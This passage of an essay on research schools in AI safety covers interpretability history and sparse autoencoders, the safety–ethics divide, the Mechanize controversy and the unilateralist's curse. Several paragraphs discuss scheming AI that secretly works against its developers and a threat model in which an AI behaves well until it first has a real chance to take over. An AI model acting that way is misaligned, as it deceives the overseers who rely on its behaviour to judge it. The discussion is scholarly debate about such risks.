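- In a looser sense, it examines a network's insides in any way.
- For some people it means whatever the newer community produces.
- For others it now means all interpretability research.

The third meaning describes the authors rather than their methods. In 2022 Neel Nanda, who now leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, wrote a popular guide that distinguished mechanistic work by its "culture" and "research taste". NLP researchers later adopted the word in its widest sense, partly to show that they were following the newer community's work. So the word can confuse even readers who know its technical definition, which makes this problem different from the one with inner and outer alignment.

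### What the newcomers rediscovered

Activation patching is a method for finding which parts of a network matter for an answer. Suppose a model completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris" and "The capital of Italy is" with "Rome". A researcher reruns the second sentence but replaces the activity in one part of the model with the activity recorded there during the first. If the answer changes to "Paris", that part carries information about the country. Nanda's guide credited the method to a 2022 paper, but two other teams had used it on neural networks in 2020. The guide also classed the method as mechanistic and the 2022 paper as not mechanistic.

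Giving the wrong team credit wastes little research time. A more wasteful example is probing, in which researchers train a simple classifier to read a fact, such as whether a word is a noun, from a model's internal activity. Around 2018 and 2019, NLP researchers noticed that many probes seemed to find more information in random numbers than in a trained model. A probe can learn the task from its own training examples, so its success may be weak evidence about the model. The researchers responded by comparing probes with simple baselines (easy methods that a new one ought to beat), limiting how complex a probe could be, and altering the activity a probe had identified to see whether the model's behaviour changed.

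The newer community also used probes and repeated many of the same debates. In 2023 Yonatan Belinkov, a founder of BlackboxNLP, complained that one paper left out about five years of relevant work, including direct precedents and better baselines. Another NLP researcher joked that people reinvent probing at that time every year.

Saphra and Wiegreffe had both published in the older community, so their history may favour it, though they discussed the paper with Olah and Nanda. They give examples of rediscovery but do not count them, so their account shows that the two communities duplicated work, but not how much time this wasted.

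### What the newcomers gained

The newer community agreed early that its problem was to reverse-engineer networks, much as a programmer might work out what an unfamiliar program does. This led to discoveries the older community had not made. The best known is the induction head, which helps a model continue a pattern. Given "ABABA", one component finds an earlier "A", others find what came after it, and the model predicts "B". NLP researchers had described many such components one at a time. The newer community explained how pairs of them work together, which excited people in both communities.

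Working apart also made recruitment easier. Newcomers could learn from a guide, post a result on a forum and join a training programme without first building a career in NLP. Charities connected to effective altruism gave millions of dollars in grants. The interviewer Robert Wiblin reported in 2025 that the field had grown from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years. Saphra and Wiegreffe, who criticise much about the newer community, credit it with making interpretability popular. Some of the field's growth would probably have happened anyway, since the success of ChatGPT made many people curious about language models.

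The community also developed its own tools, above all the sparse autoencoder, which splits a model's activity into features. NLP researchers had worked on sparse representations since at least 2018. The newer community applied the idea to much larger models, and many researchers began working on it at once after Anthropic got promising results in 2023.

### Doubts about sparse autoencoders

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at DeepMind gave this research lower priority in 2025 after testing it on a practical task, detecting harmful intent in users' messages, including messages unlike those in the training data. They hoped a detector built from sparse autoencoder features would cope better with unfamiliar messages, but a linear probe, one of the simplest tools in interpretability, outperformed it and required little compute.

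Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, had similar trouble. Sparse autoencoders at first seemed good at finding misleading patterns and poor-quality data, but simple methods did about as well. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, researchers who had run such tests describe being "tricked by promising results" until they tried hard to find a strong baseline. They were disappointed because they had wanted sparse autoencoders to do better.

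Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, thought DeepMind's test was weak evidence about sparse autoencoders in particular. In a discussion under the team's post, he argued that even a perfect list of a model's concepts might not help a detector work on new data. A team member replied that the decision did not depend on this test alone, because sparse autoencoders had failed at several other tasks and had technical problems such as missing features, while their few successes seemed contrived.

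People had wanted different things from the tool. Some had hoped for a complete and accurate inventory of what a model represents, so that nothing dangerous could hide in it. Marks had expected only a useful way of grouping a model's activity, so he was less disappointed, but he agreed that people with the larger hope had good reason to change their minds. The participants found this source of disagreement in a few exchanges, whereas Soares could not find one in many hours with people from other schools. The participants probably found it more easily because they used the same tools and had read the same experiments.

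Some researchers still saw promise in sparse autoencoders. *Methodological disaster zone*, a page by a Stanford academic, recounts how his students' study AxBench found that simple baselines were better than sparse autoencoders at steering a model's behaviour. It adds that another paper replied that sparse autoencoders could outperform those baselines. In *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, agarriga called them the best attempt so far to identify a model's concepts, but admitted that they had not helped in his own research.

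In February 2026, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues tested sparse autoencoders on artificial data built from known features, so they could check the answers (*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*). The autoencoders recovered only 9% of the true features. The researchers also asked whether the tools beat random baselines, as NLP researchers had asked about probes some seven years earlier.

### A change of aims

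By then, Google DeepMind's team had moved from trying to reverse-engineer whole models to solving particular safety problems and measuring progress on test tasks, according to its *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published at the end of 2025. The team now starts with the simplest methods, such as asking the model questions or training a probe, and develops new ones only when those fail. In his talk about the change, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), Nanda cited work at Anthropic on models that notice when someone is testing them, where simple steering had done better than complex methods. Wiblin had already reported Nanda's view that the most ambitious version of the field was "probably dead".

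A critic replying to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* thought researchers could almost never predict how the most important breakthroughs would be useful. Newton, for example, could not have predicted how mechanics would change the world before he invented it. This is a fair warning against requiring researchers to predict the uses of every project. But it doesn't show that sparse autoencoders were leading to such a breakthrough, and a field can fund some open-ended work without putting most of its people on it. Arb Research estimates that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time researchers now work on pragmatic interpretability, so it is already a substantial agenda.

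The most influential criticism came from inside the newer community. Nanda helped found the field, and he and Senthooran Rajamanoharan both worked on the DeepMind test and on Kantamneni's paper. They had access to the models and the tools, and people took their change of mind seriously because they had invested in the work themselves. They changed course without outsiders forcing them to, as MIRI did when it dropped its 2017 projects.

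In 2024, before DeepMind published its results, two outsiders, Saphra and Wiegreffe, warned that sparse autoencoders were open to many of the same criticisms as probing. If more people in the newer community had known about those criticisms, they might have insisted on strong baselines in 2023 and avoided some of the later disappointment. They might also have ignored the criticisms, since new tools often seem exempt from old problems. NLP researchers themselves began using probes before they discovered how misleading the results could be.

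### Who writes papers with whom?

The separation between AI safety and AI ethics is broader than the one in interpretability. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, tried to measure the separation between safety and ethics through co-authorship. They collected 102,329 papers from 12 conferences from 2020 to 2025, searched them for 216 terms associated with either field, and used a language model to remove irrelevant papers. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

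They classed a paper as purely safety or purely ethics if all its matching keywords came from one list, and as mixed otherwise. They then labeled each author based on all of that author's papers. To study collaboration, they kept the 4,564 authors with at least two papers and linked co-authors.

They report that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one field. The figure was 73.5% for safety authors and 68.2% for ethics authors. The overall figure is higher than both because a collaboration between the fields counts only once in the total, but counts in both fields' separate figures. For every 100 collaborations between two safety authors, these percentages imply about 77 between two ethics authors and 36 between the fields. So 177 of the 213 collaborations, or 83.1%, stayed within one field.

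This calculation has no category for mixed authors, so the headline figure appears to leave them out, even though they make up 51% of the 4,564 authors. The separation among authors who published in only one field is still real, since random pairing between groups of these sizes would have kept only about half of collaborations within one field. But the figure does not mean that four in five of all collaborations are between two people who work only on safety or two who work only on ethics. The mixed label is also imprecise, because an author can receive it for using a word such as "transparency" that both fields use.

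Roytburg and Miller then traced the shortest chains of co-authors between safety and ethics researchers and found that 58.0% of these chains passed through the best-connected 1% of authors, about 46 people. They concluded that contact between the fields depends on a few people and could easily break down.

Their comparison with random labels makes this less striking. They shuffled the safety and ethics labels among the authors without changing the network, and the same 1% still lay on 52.9% of the chains. A few prolific authors hold most research networks together, whatever the subject. The division between safety and ethics seems to account for only about five percentage points of the concentration.

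The lengths of the chains between authors give modest support for a divide. Within five steps, 16.9% of pairs with one safety and one ethics author could reach each other, compared with 21.5% when the field labels were assigned at random. Only 15.0% of pairs of ethics authors could do so, which suggests that ethics research is rather scattered too. At seven steps, the gap between cross-field pairs and the average for pairs within a field was no longer statistically significant.

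### What counts as safety?

The size of the divide also depends on who counts as a safety researcher. Roytburg and Miller's definition includes work on making any AI system reliable. *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) uses a narrower one, limited to understanding, aligning or securing highly capable systems. When Silva and Oduro matched the two sets of papers, only 27.3% of those Roytburg and Miller had labelled safety also counted as safety under the narrower definition. About 31% were classified as reliability and explanation, and 32% as general machine learning. Much of the measured gap may therefore be between ethics and ordinary technical research, rather than between ethics and the scenes around MIRI or Constellation.

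*AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) prefers the broad definition. It reviews 383 papers, mostly peer-reviewed, and sorts them by the risks they address. The largest group deals with noise and outliers, which can, for example, make a classifier fail when its data contain errors. The smallest group deals with undesirable behaviour and includes the few papers about superintelligent AI escaping human control.

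"AI Safety for Everyone" argues that people should stop treating AI safety as mainly a project to prevent existential catastrophe. This view can exclude researchers who care about other dangers, mislead the public about what the field does, and turn people who doubt the predictions of extinction against safety measures. The paper prefers to treat AI safety as a continuation of safety engineering in fields such as aviation and medicine, but says existential risk still deserves serious study.

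The review shows that people can do a great deal of safety work without believing in existential risk, but it is weaker evidence about what most people in the AI safety community do. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh searched for papers containing forms of "safe", "robust" or "align", so they were bound to find many about robustness. They ran the search in November 2023. They acknowledge that they left out LessWrong, the Alignment Forum and most unreviewed papers, where much of the work on catastrophic risk appears.

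| Study | Papers examined | What counts as safety | Main finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh | 383, mostly peer-reviewed | Any research motivated by the need for safe AI | The most common concern is noise and outliers |
| Roytburg and Miller | 6,442 on safety or ethics | Robustness and explanation as well as alignment and catastrophic risk | Authors who work in one field mostly write with others in that field |
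| Silva and Oduro | 69,290 on all of machine learning, NLP and AI ethics | Understanding, aligning or securing highly capable systems | Safety grew from 0.5% of papers in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025 and overtook ethics |

Silva and Oduro also found that the two fields rely on different evidence. They had language models classify each paper from its title and abstract. About 11% of safety papers mentioned harm to people or social groups, compared with 78% of ethics papers. About 1% of safety papers and 10% of ethics papers used data from human participants.

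In one of their examples, several papers found that methods for making models safer, such as filters for toxic language, harm speakers of African American English. These papers presented the problem as one of ethics. Of the 254 papers that focused on race, only three described the harm in terms of safety. More than half appeared at three ethics conferences, where safety researchers seldom publish, so a team that builds filters could easily miss evidence that its methods hurt people.

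Some of these results follow from the definitions, because Silva and Oduro usually classed social bias in language models as ethics. They recognised this, so they also recorded the words each abstract used for the harm, regardless of the paper's field. They attribute the safety movement's neglect of racism to its intellectual roots, which they link to eugenics. Their counts cannot test that explanation, because abstracts show what researchers chose to mention but not why.

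### The case against insularity

Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* looks at why AI safety researchers developed their own institutions. Transformer is an AI news site whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, the AI safety funder formerly called Open Philanthropy. David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, recalled that until recently most academics dismissed alignment as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra compared the reaction to people's suspicion of someone trying to recruit them to a religion. Early safety researchers therefore had limited opportunities in universities, even if they wanted them.

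They then found they could manage without universities. Coefficient Giving has directed more than $205 million towards work on advanced AI since January 2024, and many researchers and funders live in the same few cities, work together or date one another. In 2023 Krueger listed the reasons safety researchers outside universities gave him for not publishing at machine learning conferences: they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, they didn't know how to write such papers, and they were too busy.

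Transformer argues that this closeness lets a few ideas dominate without proper scrutiny. It cites a paper on "scheming", in which an AI secretly works against its developers. The paper warns that a small group of researchers who expect such behaviour might read too much into their results, as scientists who tried to teach language to apes had done 50 years earlier. It treats the risk of scheming as serious and calls for stronger evidence. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called the enthusiasm for mechanistic interpretability "misguided" and blamed it on the preferences of Anthropic's leaders and related grantmakers.

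The researchers who defended the arrangement mostly cited speed. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, a non-profit that tests AI models, said that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which he compared to three years in other fields. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said that someone who expects AGI within two years may feel there is no time to write papers. Universities also rarely have the computing power to train the largest models, and overworked reviewers increasingly use ChatGPT to do their reviews.

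These are good reasons to publish first and seek review afterwards. They don't explain why a researcher would fail to read existing work, which usually takes much less time than repeating it. Ending the isolation also wouldn't necessarily require traditional peer review. DeepMind's team published its negative results on a forum within the community, where anyone could read and criticise them.

### Different assumptions or different institutions?

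The interpretability communities separated mainly because of their institutions. Their members had different reasons for studying language models, but a researcher who fears extinction can use the same probe as one who is curious about grammar. Saphra and Wiegreffe attribute the confusion over the word "mechanistic" to a historical accident, in which one group entered the other's subject without noticing. Separate venues and funders then kept the two groups apart. Contact has since improved. The newer community's workshops invite NLP researchers, its members publish at machine learning conferences, and BlackboxNLP held a joint panel in 2023. At that event, Nanda conceded that the newer community still neglected NLP's own venues.

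Safety and ethics researchers also have disagreements that would remain even if they all attended the same conferences. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, has said he considers the possibility of digital intelligence replacing humans a more serious threat than discrimination by AI. Many ethics researchers believe that such fears draw money and attention away from people whom AI is already harming. On the other side, some engineers complain that calls for justice are too vague to use when building a system.

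Different assumptions do not explain the whole separation, though. Both communities want to understand why a model gives a particular answer, which ethics researchers tend to call transparency and safety researchers call interpretability. Both need people to supervise complicated systems. On these questions, separate venues and mutual suspicion probably do more to keep the communities apart than different assumptions do. Suspicion also reinforces itself, because people who never work together learn about one another mostly from public arguments.

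Interpretability researchers repeated work and credited the wrong authors. Safety and ethics researchers use such different methods that they may repeat less of each other's work, but they miss findings that bear on their own. There is no citation count for either case. Roytburg and Miller measured co-authorship instead because citations are a noisy measure of influence, so their study cannot show whether safety and ethics researchers read one another.

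Influence on policy is a concern mainly in the second case. Silva and Oduro report that most AI companies' safety frameworks require extra safeguards when a model shows dangerous abilities in areas such as weapons or hacking, but not when it discriminates. NVIDIA and Cohere are exceptions. Roytburg and Miller complain that international reports on AI safety neglect fairness, while UNESCO's recommendations on AI ethics offer few technical solutions and leave out long-term catastrophe. These gaps may reflect the divide between the two communities, but a company might also leave out discrimination because other laws and policies already cover it.

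Roytburg and Miller propose shared tests as one way to bring the fields together. To pass, a model might have to both resist attempts to make it misbehave and treat different groups fairly. Researchers could use such a test to check whether a toxicity filter works equally well for speakers of different dialects, even if they disagree about superintelligence. They would still disagree about how to divide money and attention between present and future harms.

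## What happens when a school acts on conclusions the others reject?

The interpretability communities mostly wasted their own time by working apart. A school can harm other people more by acting on conclusions that the rest of the field considers dangerous. In April 2025, critics accused three researchers from Epoch of doing this by launching Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work.

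### Views that support each other

O'Gara attributed a package of views to the Epoch scene: long timelines, gradual progress, eventual explosive growth, optimism about alignment, worry about overregulation and about hostility towards China, and support for AI rights. Each of these views makes some of the others more plausible. If AI improves slowly, developers have time to find and fix faults, so alignment looks easier. If alignment will probably go well, rules that slow AI down mostly delay its benefits, and the more growth someone expects, the more benefit they expect to lose with each year of delay. A gradual transition also gives less reason to fear that China will suddenly gain a decisive lead. Someone who thinks AI systems could have their own interests may also be less alarmed by a future where those systems hold a lot of power.

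Some of the links are weak. A person can expect AGI in 2060 and still expect it to kill everyone, since extra time helps only if researchers use it well. People within the scene can also change their views on dates. Matthew Barnett answered the complaint about Epoch's disgust at short timelines by saying that his own timelines had become shorter.

Another commenter had listened to a three-hour interview with Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who founded Mechanize with Barnett. The commenter thought the two made excellent points about bottlenecks, such as the need for physical experiments and computing power, but that these points did not justify expecting a wait of 25 years or more. The commenter suspected they had talked themselves into long timelines so they could work on an exciting project.

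### Data that opponents also use

In its founding announcement, Epoch said it aimed to support AI strategy and improve forecasts of AI that could change society as much as the industrial revolution did. People can use its data without accepting its members' worldview. The commenter who said some schools muddy the waters also praised Epoch's research. Jaime Sevilla, who leads Epoch, pointed out that *AI 2027* relies heavily on Epoch's work, although he disagrees with that scenario.

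Sevilla said that Epoch's staff held a range of views and that his own were not the organisation's. He helped start Epoch to get more evidence about AI risk, and became more sceptical of the risk as he learned more. He would not accept a 100-year delay to cut the chance that AI is bad for the world from 15% to 1%, because everyone he knows would probably be dead by then. He would seriously consider the delay if it made the chance 100 times smaller.

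Data can help people whose aims its creators reject. A benchmark of tasks AI cannot yet do helps safety researchers track AI's progress, but it also gives companies a target to train for.

### The founding of Mechanize

Besiroglu had co-founded Epoch in 2022. Dyos (2025), in *A tech founder is getting skewered online*, reported that he and Erdil would stay at Epoch for about another month and that Barnett had already left. Mechanize planned to build simulated workplaces, tests and training data to help AI systems learn to do people's jobs. It described its potential market as the wages of everyone in the world, about $60 trillion a year. Besiroglu said the company would start with white-collar work, and it later focused on software engineering.

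Holly Elmore, who directs the campaign group PauseAI US, called Besiroglu "a traitor". Others asked whether Epoch's research had been helping AI companies all along. Open Philanthropy had given Epoch millions of dollars, and some critics said this money had ended up supporting a company that speeds up AI. One of these critics, who had no firm evidence that the founders had built Mechanize while at Epoch, later clarified that Open Philanthropy had not knowingly funded it.

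Chris Leong made a more general complaint on the Effective Altruism Forum. Forecasting groups benefit from hiring people with different views, and other researchers benefit from sharing information freely with these groups. Leong argued that both practices depend on trust, and that staff destroy that trust when they use what they learn to start a company that speeds up AI. He expected funders to become more reluctant to support Epoch as a result.

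A reply under his post said he was asking for two incompatible things. If Epoch hires people who doubt the danger, some of them will see nothing wrong with building such a company. If it hires only people who fear AI, its forecasts will repeat their assumptions. Someone else suggested, as a partial solution, that Epoch could hire people who expect AGI to arrive late but still think it very dangerous, or who put the risk at one in 1,000 and consider that too high. This would preserve some variety but still exclude the view that Barnett and his co-founders hold.

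Barnett's main defence was that faster AI would bring medical and economic benefits to people alive today, without predictably causing long-term harm large enough to outweigh them. He also thought a "software singularity", in which AI rapidly improves its own software, was unlikely. Many critics disagree with him mainly on this point, because they think AI able to do all software engineering would also speed up AI research. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, was sympathetic to the view that even if the founders were right about AI, they could probably have found a more effective way to do good than the company. He also gave some weight to being cooperative.

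Some critics attributed the founders' views to money. Barnett replied that he had argued publicly against AI pauses since at least 2023, well before he planned to start a company, and that social groups influence people's opinions far more than money does. His record is good evidence that his views did not come from having the company. But it does not address another commenter's worry that optimists can easily find profitable work that depends on their staying optimistic.

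### The essay against stories of doom

The founders replied to their critics at length in November 2025, in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025). They complained that "no single text" unified the AI safety community, so they answered *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Soares that they considered the closest thing to a standard case. The complaint is fair, because a critic who refutes one school's argument can always be told that another school has a better one. But for the same reason, refuting the book would not refute the arguments of the many researchers who worry about AI on other grounds.

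Yudkowsky and Soares argue in the book that today's training methods will produce AI with alien preferences, and that once this AI is powerful enough, it will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing them. Barnett and colleagues object that this theory makes no predictions about existing models that could prove it wrong. Millions of people use AI every day, often in situations its training did not cover, and they rarely if ever catch it plotting to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that friendly behaviour is weak evidence because developers trained the AI to appear friendly. Barnett and colleagues say that, by that reasoning, a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office might be planning to poison everyone.

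Barnett and colleagues also reject the book's comparison between training and evolution, because evolution can change an animal's genes but not what it learns during its life, whereas training adjusts every parameter in a neural network. They think training is more like raising a child in a culture that condemns lending money at interest, where the child will predictably come to condemn it too. One reader of the essay replied that developers choose only a scoring rule and a method of updating the parameters, both simple enough to fit into DNA, and have little control over the details that follow. The reply shows that adjusting every parameter is not the same as controlling the goals a system develops, though it does not make evolution a good guide to AI.

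Yudkowsky and Soares also say that engineers will get only one try. Engineers can test an AI while it is too weak to kill everyone, but their methods have to work once it is strong enough to do so. Barnett and colleagues answer that power comes in degrees. Microsoft, for example, would be hard to shut down but could not easily take over the world. They expect AI to pass through a similar stage, in which developers can find problems and fix them, as they did between GPT-1 and GPT-5.

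The best reply accepts that power comes in degrees. S.K., in *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, points out that no current model could take over the world or survive without people, so even a hostile one would have little reason to try. Both theories therefore predict that weak AI will behave well. An AI may eventually have a real chance of taking over for the first time, and earlier tests will not have shown how it behaves then.

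This also means the charge of unfalsifiability applies to both sides. If two theories predict the same behaviour from today's models, that behaviour cannot be evidence against only one of them. *Thoughts on likelihood of existential risks*, a sympathetic response to the essay, says that an argument with little empirical evidence may still be right, and that people's estimates depend largely on their priors.

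The essay is most convincing as a criticism of the book's confidence, because a theory that nobody can test on existing systems is a poor basis for near certainty. But caution does not require near certainty. S.K. notes that even a 20% chance of extinction would be a good reason not to build superintelligent AI.

### How the forecasts stand in 2026

In 2025 one of Mechanize's founders predicted that AGI was 30 to 40 years away, while the best-known people surveyed at the end of that year said two to 20 years. Some developments by late 2026 make the longer wait less likely, though they can't refute a forecast for 2055 or later. For example, Amodei claims that AI has begun to help build its own successors, but he runs a company that sells AI.

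Barnett's doubts about a software singularity will be tested much sooner. He expects AI to automate software work and denies only that this will make progress surge, so AI that helps with research does not prove him wrong. If progress accelerated sharply once AI was doing most of that work, he would be wrong about the claim his critics care about most.

In the comments on *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* in early 2026, Barnett still defended speeding up AI. He called himself one of very few people who had studied the arguments for AI risk closely but openly worked to accelerate AI. Epoch has continued to work with people who expect much faster progress, including the AI Futures Project, its partner in the study of forecasts for 2025.

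### When one group can act for everyone

Soares advises researchers to follow their own direction unless this means "burning the commons" (damaging something everyone relies on). Leong used almost the same phrase about Mechanize. The exception is hard to apply because people who start a harmful project may believe it will help everyone.

Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg showed in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* why sincerity is not enough. Suppose several groups could each start a project that would affect everyone, and each will do so if it thinks the project is good. If the project is in fact harmful, each group has some chance p of wrongly judging it good. If N groups make independent judgements, the chance that at least one goes ahead is:

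1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

If five groups each have a 10% chance of wrongly judging a harmful action to be worthwhile, and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one makes this mistake is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. The most optimistic group then decides for all of them. Bostrom and his colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse. It can happen even when no group is selfish or biased.

The chance of error depends on how harmful the project is. In the paper's main example, each group's estimate is the project's true value plus a random error drawn from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. If the true value is −1, each group has about a 16% chance of thinking it positive, and the chance that at least one of five groups goes ahead is 58%. If the true value is −3, that chance is below 1%. The curse is therefore most dangerous for projects whose harm is easy to miss. In 1859 Thomas Austin,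 a wealthy landowner, had a dozen or two rabbits brought to Australia for hunting because he thought a few could do little harm. Their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

The same formula favoured having more researchers in the example based on Kitcher's chemists, because one success was enough to solve the problem and nobody had to use the failed attempts. Here, though, one mistake is enough to harm everyone. So a field can benefit from having many schools that study different ideas and still suffer if each acts on its own conclusions.

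The curse can also work in reverse, when a plan needs everyone's cooperation and any one group can spoil it. A voluntary agreement to slow AI development would have this weakness, because the company least worried about the danger could end it by refusing to slow down.

Mechanize fits the model only partly. The model assumes that everyone acts for the common good, but Mechanize's founders may profit from the company. One start-up is also unlikely to determine the pace of AI, since many larger companies are trying to automate work. A defender of the founders asked why people were treating Mechanize as a serious threat. The model applies better to actions that a single group can take and nobody can reverse, such as releasing the parameters of a dangerous AI system.

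### Three ways to avoid the curse

Bostrom and his co-authors propose that groups in this position become less willing to act alone, and they describe three ways to do it.

Groups that share their evidence and arguments may come to agree. But sharing takes time, the information itself may be dangerous, and people often still disagree afterwards, as the participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's study did.

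A group can allow for being the most optimistic by asking what the project is probably worth if everyone else has judged it harmful. Careful bidders at an auction similarly bid less than their own estimate, because the winner is usually the person who overestimated most. In one version of the model, a group on its own should act if its estimate is above 0. With two groups, each should wait for an estimate above 0.54, and with four, above 1. This method works even if the groups never speak, but they need a rough idea of how many others could act.

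**Deferring in action.** Each group keeps its own opinion but lets an institution or a vote decide what to do. The paper's slogan for this is "comply in action, defy in thought". In 1974 American biologists agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, until they could discuss its safety. They kept to the agreement until a conference at Asilomar, California, in February 1975 produced guidelines for resuming it.

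Deference best fits the argument for separate schools, because it lets a school develop an unpopular idea fully without imposing the consequences on everyone else. But someone has to decide who votes. A vote among people able to build a dangerous AI would leave out those who thought it was a bad idea and never learned how to build one. A vote among AI safety researchers would probably have gone against Mechanize, but the founders could have replied that the vote left out the people whom faster AI progress might cure.

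### What shared assumptions change

The 41% figure assumes that the five groups make their mistakes independently. But groups that read the same texts and employ one another's former staff are likely to make some of the same mistakes. In the extreme case, they are always right or wrong together. The table compares this case with full independence, again using a 10% chance of error for each group.

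| Chance that a harmful project goes ahead | Each group acts on its own judgement | All five follow a majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| Groups make independent mistakes | 41% | 0.9% |
| Groups make the same mistakes | 10% | 10% |

Shared assumptions make it less likely that one of the five groups will act alone, but they also mean the groups will all be wrong together, and then a vote among them provides no protection. Independent groups are more dangerous than groups with shared assumptions if each does as it likes, but safer if they decide together. Real schools fall between full independence and fully shared assumptions. The three founders of Mechanize, for example, developed their ideas in the same scene, so their judgements should count for less than three independent ones.

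One objection is that much progress began with people who ignored their peers. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which showed how hopeless the Vietnam War was, although most others with access to them presumably thought he should not. Bostrom and his co-authors reply that people may remember the successes of such rebels better than their failures. They also accept that acting alone may have done more good than harm when societies were too deferential, but suspect it is less needed in modern science, which rewards originality.

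Separating research from action does not always settle what a school may do, because publishing can itself be an irreversible act. In the late 1970s, staff at *The Progressive*, an American magazine, figured out how a hydrogen bomb works and published the explanation because they thought secrecy was fuelling the Cold War. Until then, only four governments are thought to have known the mechanism, and all four had kept it secret.

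## How can an outsider tell a productive school from a mistaken one?

When a school asks for money, recruits or freedom to work as it sees fit, outsiders have to judge whether it is likely to be right, and most of them have not read enough to know. A reader who finds an essay confusing can't tell from the confusion alone whether they lack the background or have noticed that the argument doesn't work.

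Confusion is therefore weak evidence that a school is mistaken. Suppose a newcomer finds 80% of essays from sound but unfamiliar schools confusing, and 90% of essays from mistaken ones. If they initially thought a school had a 50% chance of being mistaken, one confusing essay should raise their estimate only to about 53%.

### Judging a school by its own standards

The LessWrong user who brought up Alasdair MacIntyre in O'Gara's thread thought Chris's complaint about Matthew Barnett described how any unfamiliar tradition looks from outside. Some of its claims look obvious and others oddly framed. Its members seem preoccupied with unimportant things and likely to mislead beginners.

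MacIntyre, who wrote mainly about ethics, complained in his Gifford Lectures, *Rival Versions of Moral Enquiry* (1987), that philosophers argue without getting any closer to a decision. In *Whose Justice? Which Rationality?* (1988), he argued that this happens because all reasoning follows the standards of some tradition, such as Aristotle's or Hume's, so nobody can judge two traditions from neutral ground.

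He still thought people could have good reasons to change sides. Miner, in *Lakatos and MacIntyre on Incommensurability and the Rationality of Theory-change*, reconstructs the argument in three steps:

1. Two theories are rivals only if they have the same subject. Newton and quantum physicists mean different things by "mass", but both mean the property of bodies that determines their relative motion.
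2. A tradition can fail by its own standards, without anyone imposing standards from outside.
3. Such a failure gives members a reason to leave. They have a reason to join a rival only if the rival can also explain why their old tradition failed.

The last step resembles what people do after a personal shock. MacIntyre's *Epistemological crises, dramatic narrative, and the philosophy of science* gives the example of someone who believes their colleagues value them highly and is suddenly fired. They need a new account of their situation, and a good one will also explain how they came to be so wrong.

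MIRI's history shows how this could work in AI safety. Soares judged that its 2017 programme had largely failed by MIRI's own aims. A prosaic researcher might say it failed because nobody can design safe AI without experimenting on real systems. But MIRI's leaders were no more hopeful about the prosaic approach, so on MacIntyre's account they could reasonably give up their own programme without joining the prosaic school.

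Miner points out two difficulties with judging a school by its own standards. Every theory falls short of its standards at times, and its supporters can usually describe this as a temporary setback. A school can also pass by setting easy standards. Researchers who want a method that will work on an AI of any ability will fail for much longer than those who want to improve next year's model, but may be working on the more important problem.

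MacIntyre's test also requires a judge who understands both schools, and few outsiders do. Outsiders can ask people who have worked in two schools, such as Buck Shlegeris, who went from MIRI to Redwood. But people who have left a school may remember its faults better than its strengths, so it helps to also ask people who moved the other way.

### Solving a problem that rivals care about

Thomas Kwa, an AI safety researcher, proposed a test that requires less of the outsider. Kuhn had written that a paradigm gains its status by doing better than its competitors at a few problems that practitioners already "recognize as acute". Kwa concluded that if alignment is still pre-paradigmatic, researchers should find out which problems rival groups think are important and try to solve those problems with their own methods. He named five people to represent different groups: Nate Soares, Paul Christiano,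 Dan Hendrycks, Jan Leike and David Bau. If a result solved a problem that all five cared about, an outsider could take it as a sign that the approach behind it was at least partly right, even without understanding the approach.

Kwa was arguing against John Wentworth, who had advised researchers in a field without a paradigm yet to spend a lot of effort explaining their frames (their basic ways of looking at the problem), tools and strategy. Wentworth thought these explanations would spread ideas and eventually create a paradigm. Kwa replied that a field gets a paradigm when somebody's results impress everyone, not when people talk until they all agree on a weighted average of their frames. He still wanted researchers to talk to other schools, but mainly to learn what those schools needed.

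Past cases give Kwa some support. Franklin won over most electricians by explaining how the Leyden jar worked, which they all wanted to know. Induction heads impressed NLP researchers who had no interest in preventing human extinction. The test can also count against a school's tools. Sparse autoencoders did worse than a simple probe at detecting harmful intent, a task people could see was useful whatever they thought of the tools.

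But a result can only impress people who understand what it solves. Researchers who disagree about what "outer alignment" means may not agree that somebody has achieved it, so some of the explaining Wentworth recommends has to come first. Kwa accepts that researchers need time to develop their frames before they can solve anything with them. The two disagree mainly about what researchers should do next. Kwa's advice is more useful to outsiders, because they find it hard to assess a long explanation of an unfamiliar frame.

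Kwa's test works badly for a school whose main claim is that everyone else has chosen the wrong problems. If a MIRI researcher found a better way to stop today's chatbots from flattering their users, other schools would be impressed, but the result would be little evidence about whether MIRI is right about superintelligence. A school can also pass the test for reasons unrelated to its long-term plan. RLHF solved a problem that companies and their customers cared about, yet even its supporters expect it to fail once people can no longer judge an AI's work.

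### Predicting something new

Imre Lakatos's test works even when rivals disagree about which problems matter. He thought members of a programme could reasonably protect its hard core when a prediction failed, but in his radio talk *Science and Pseudoscience* (Lakatos, 1973) he explained how to tell whether they were making progress. A programme is progressing if its theory leads people to unexpected facts, and degenerating if its members only invent theories to fit known facts.

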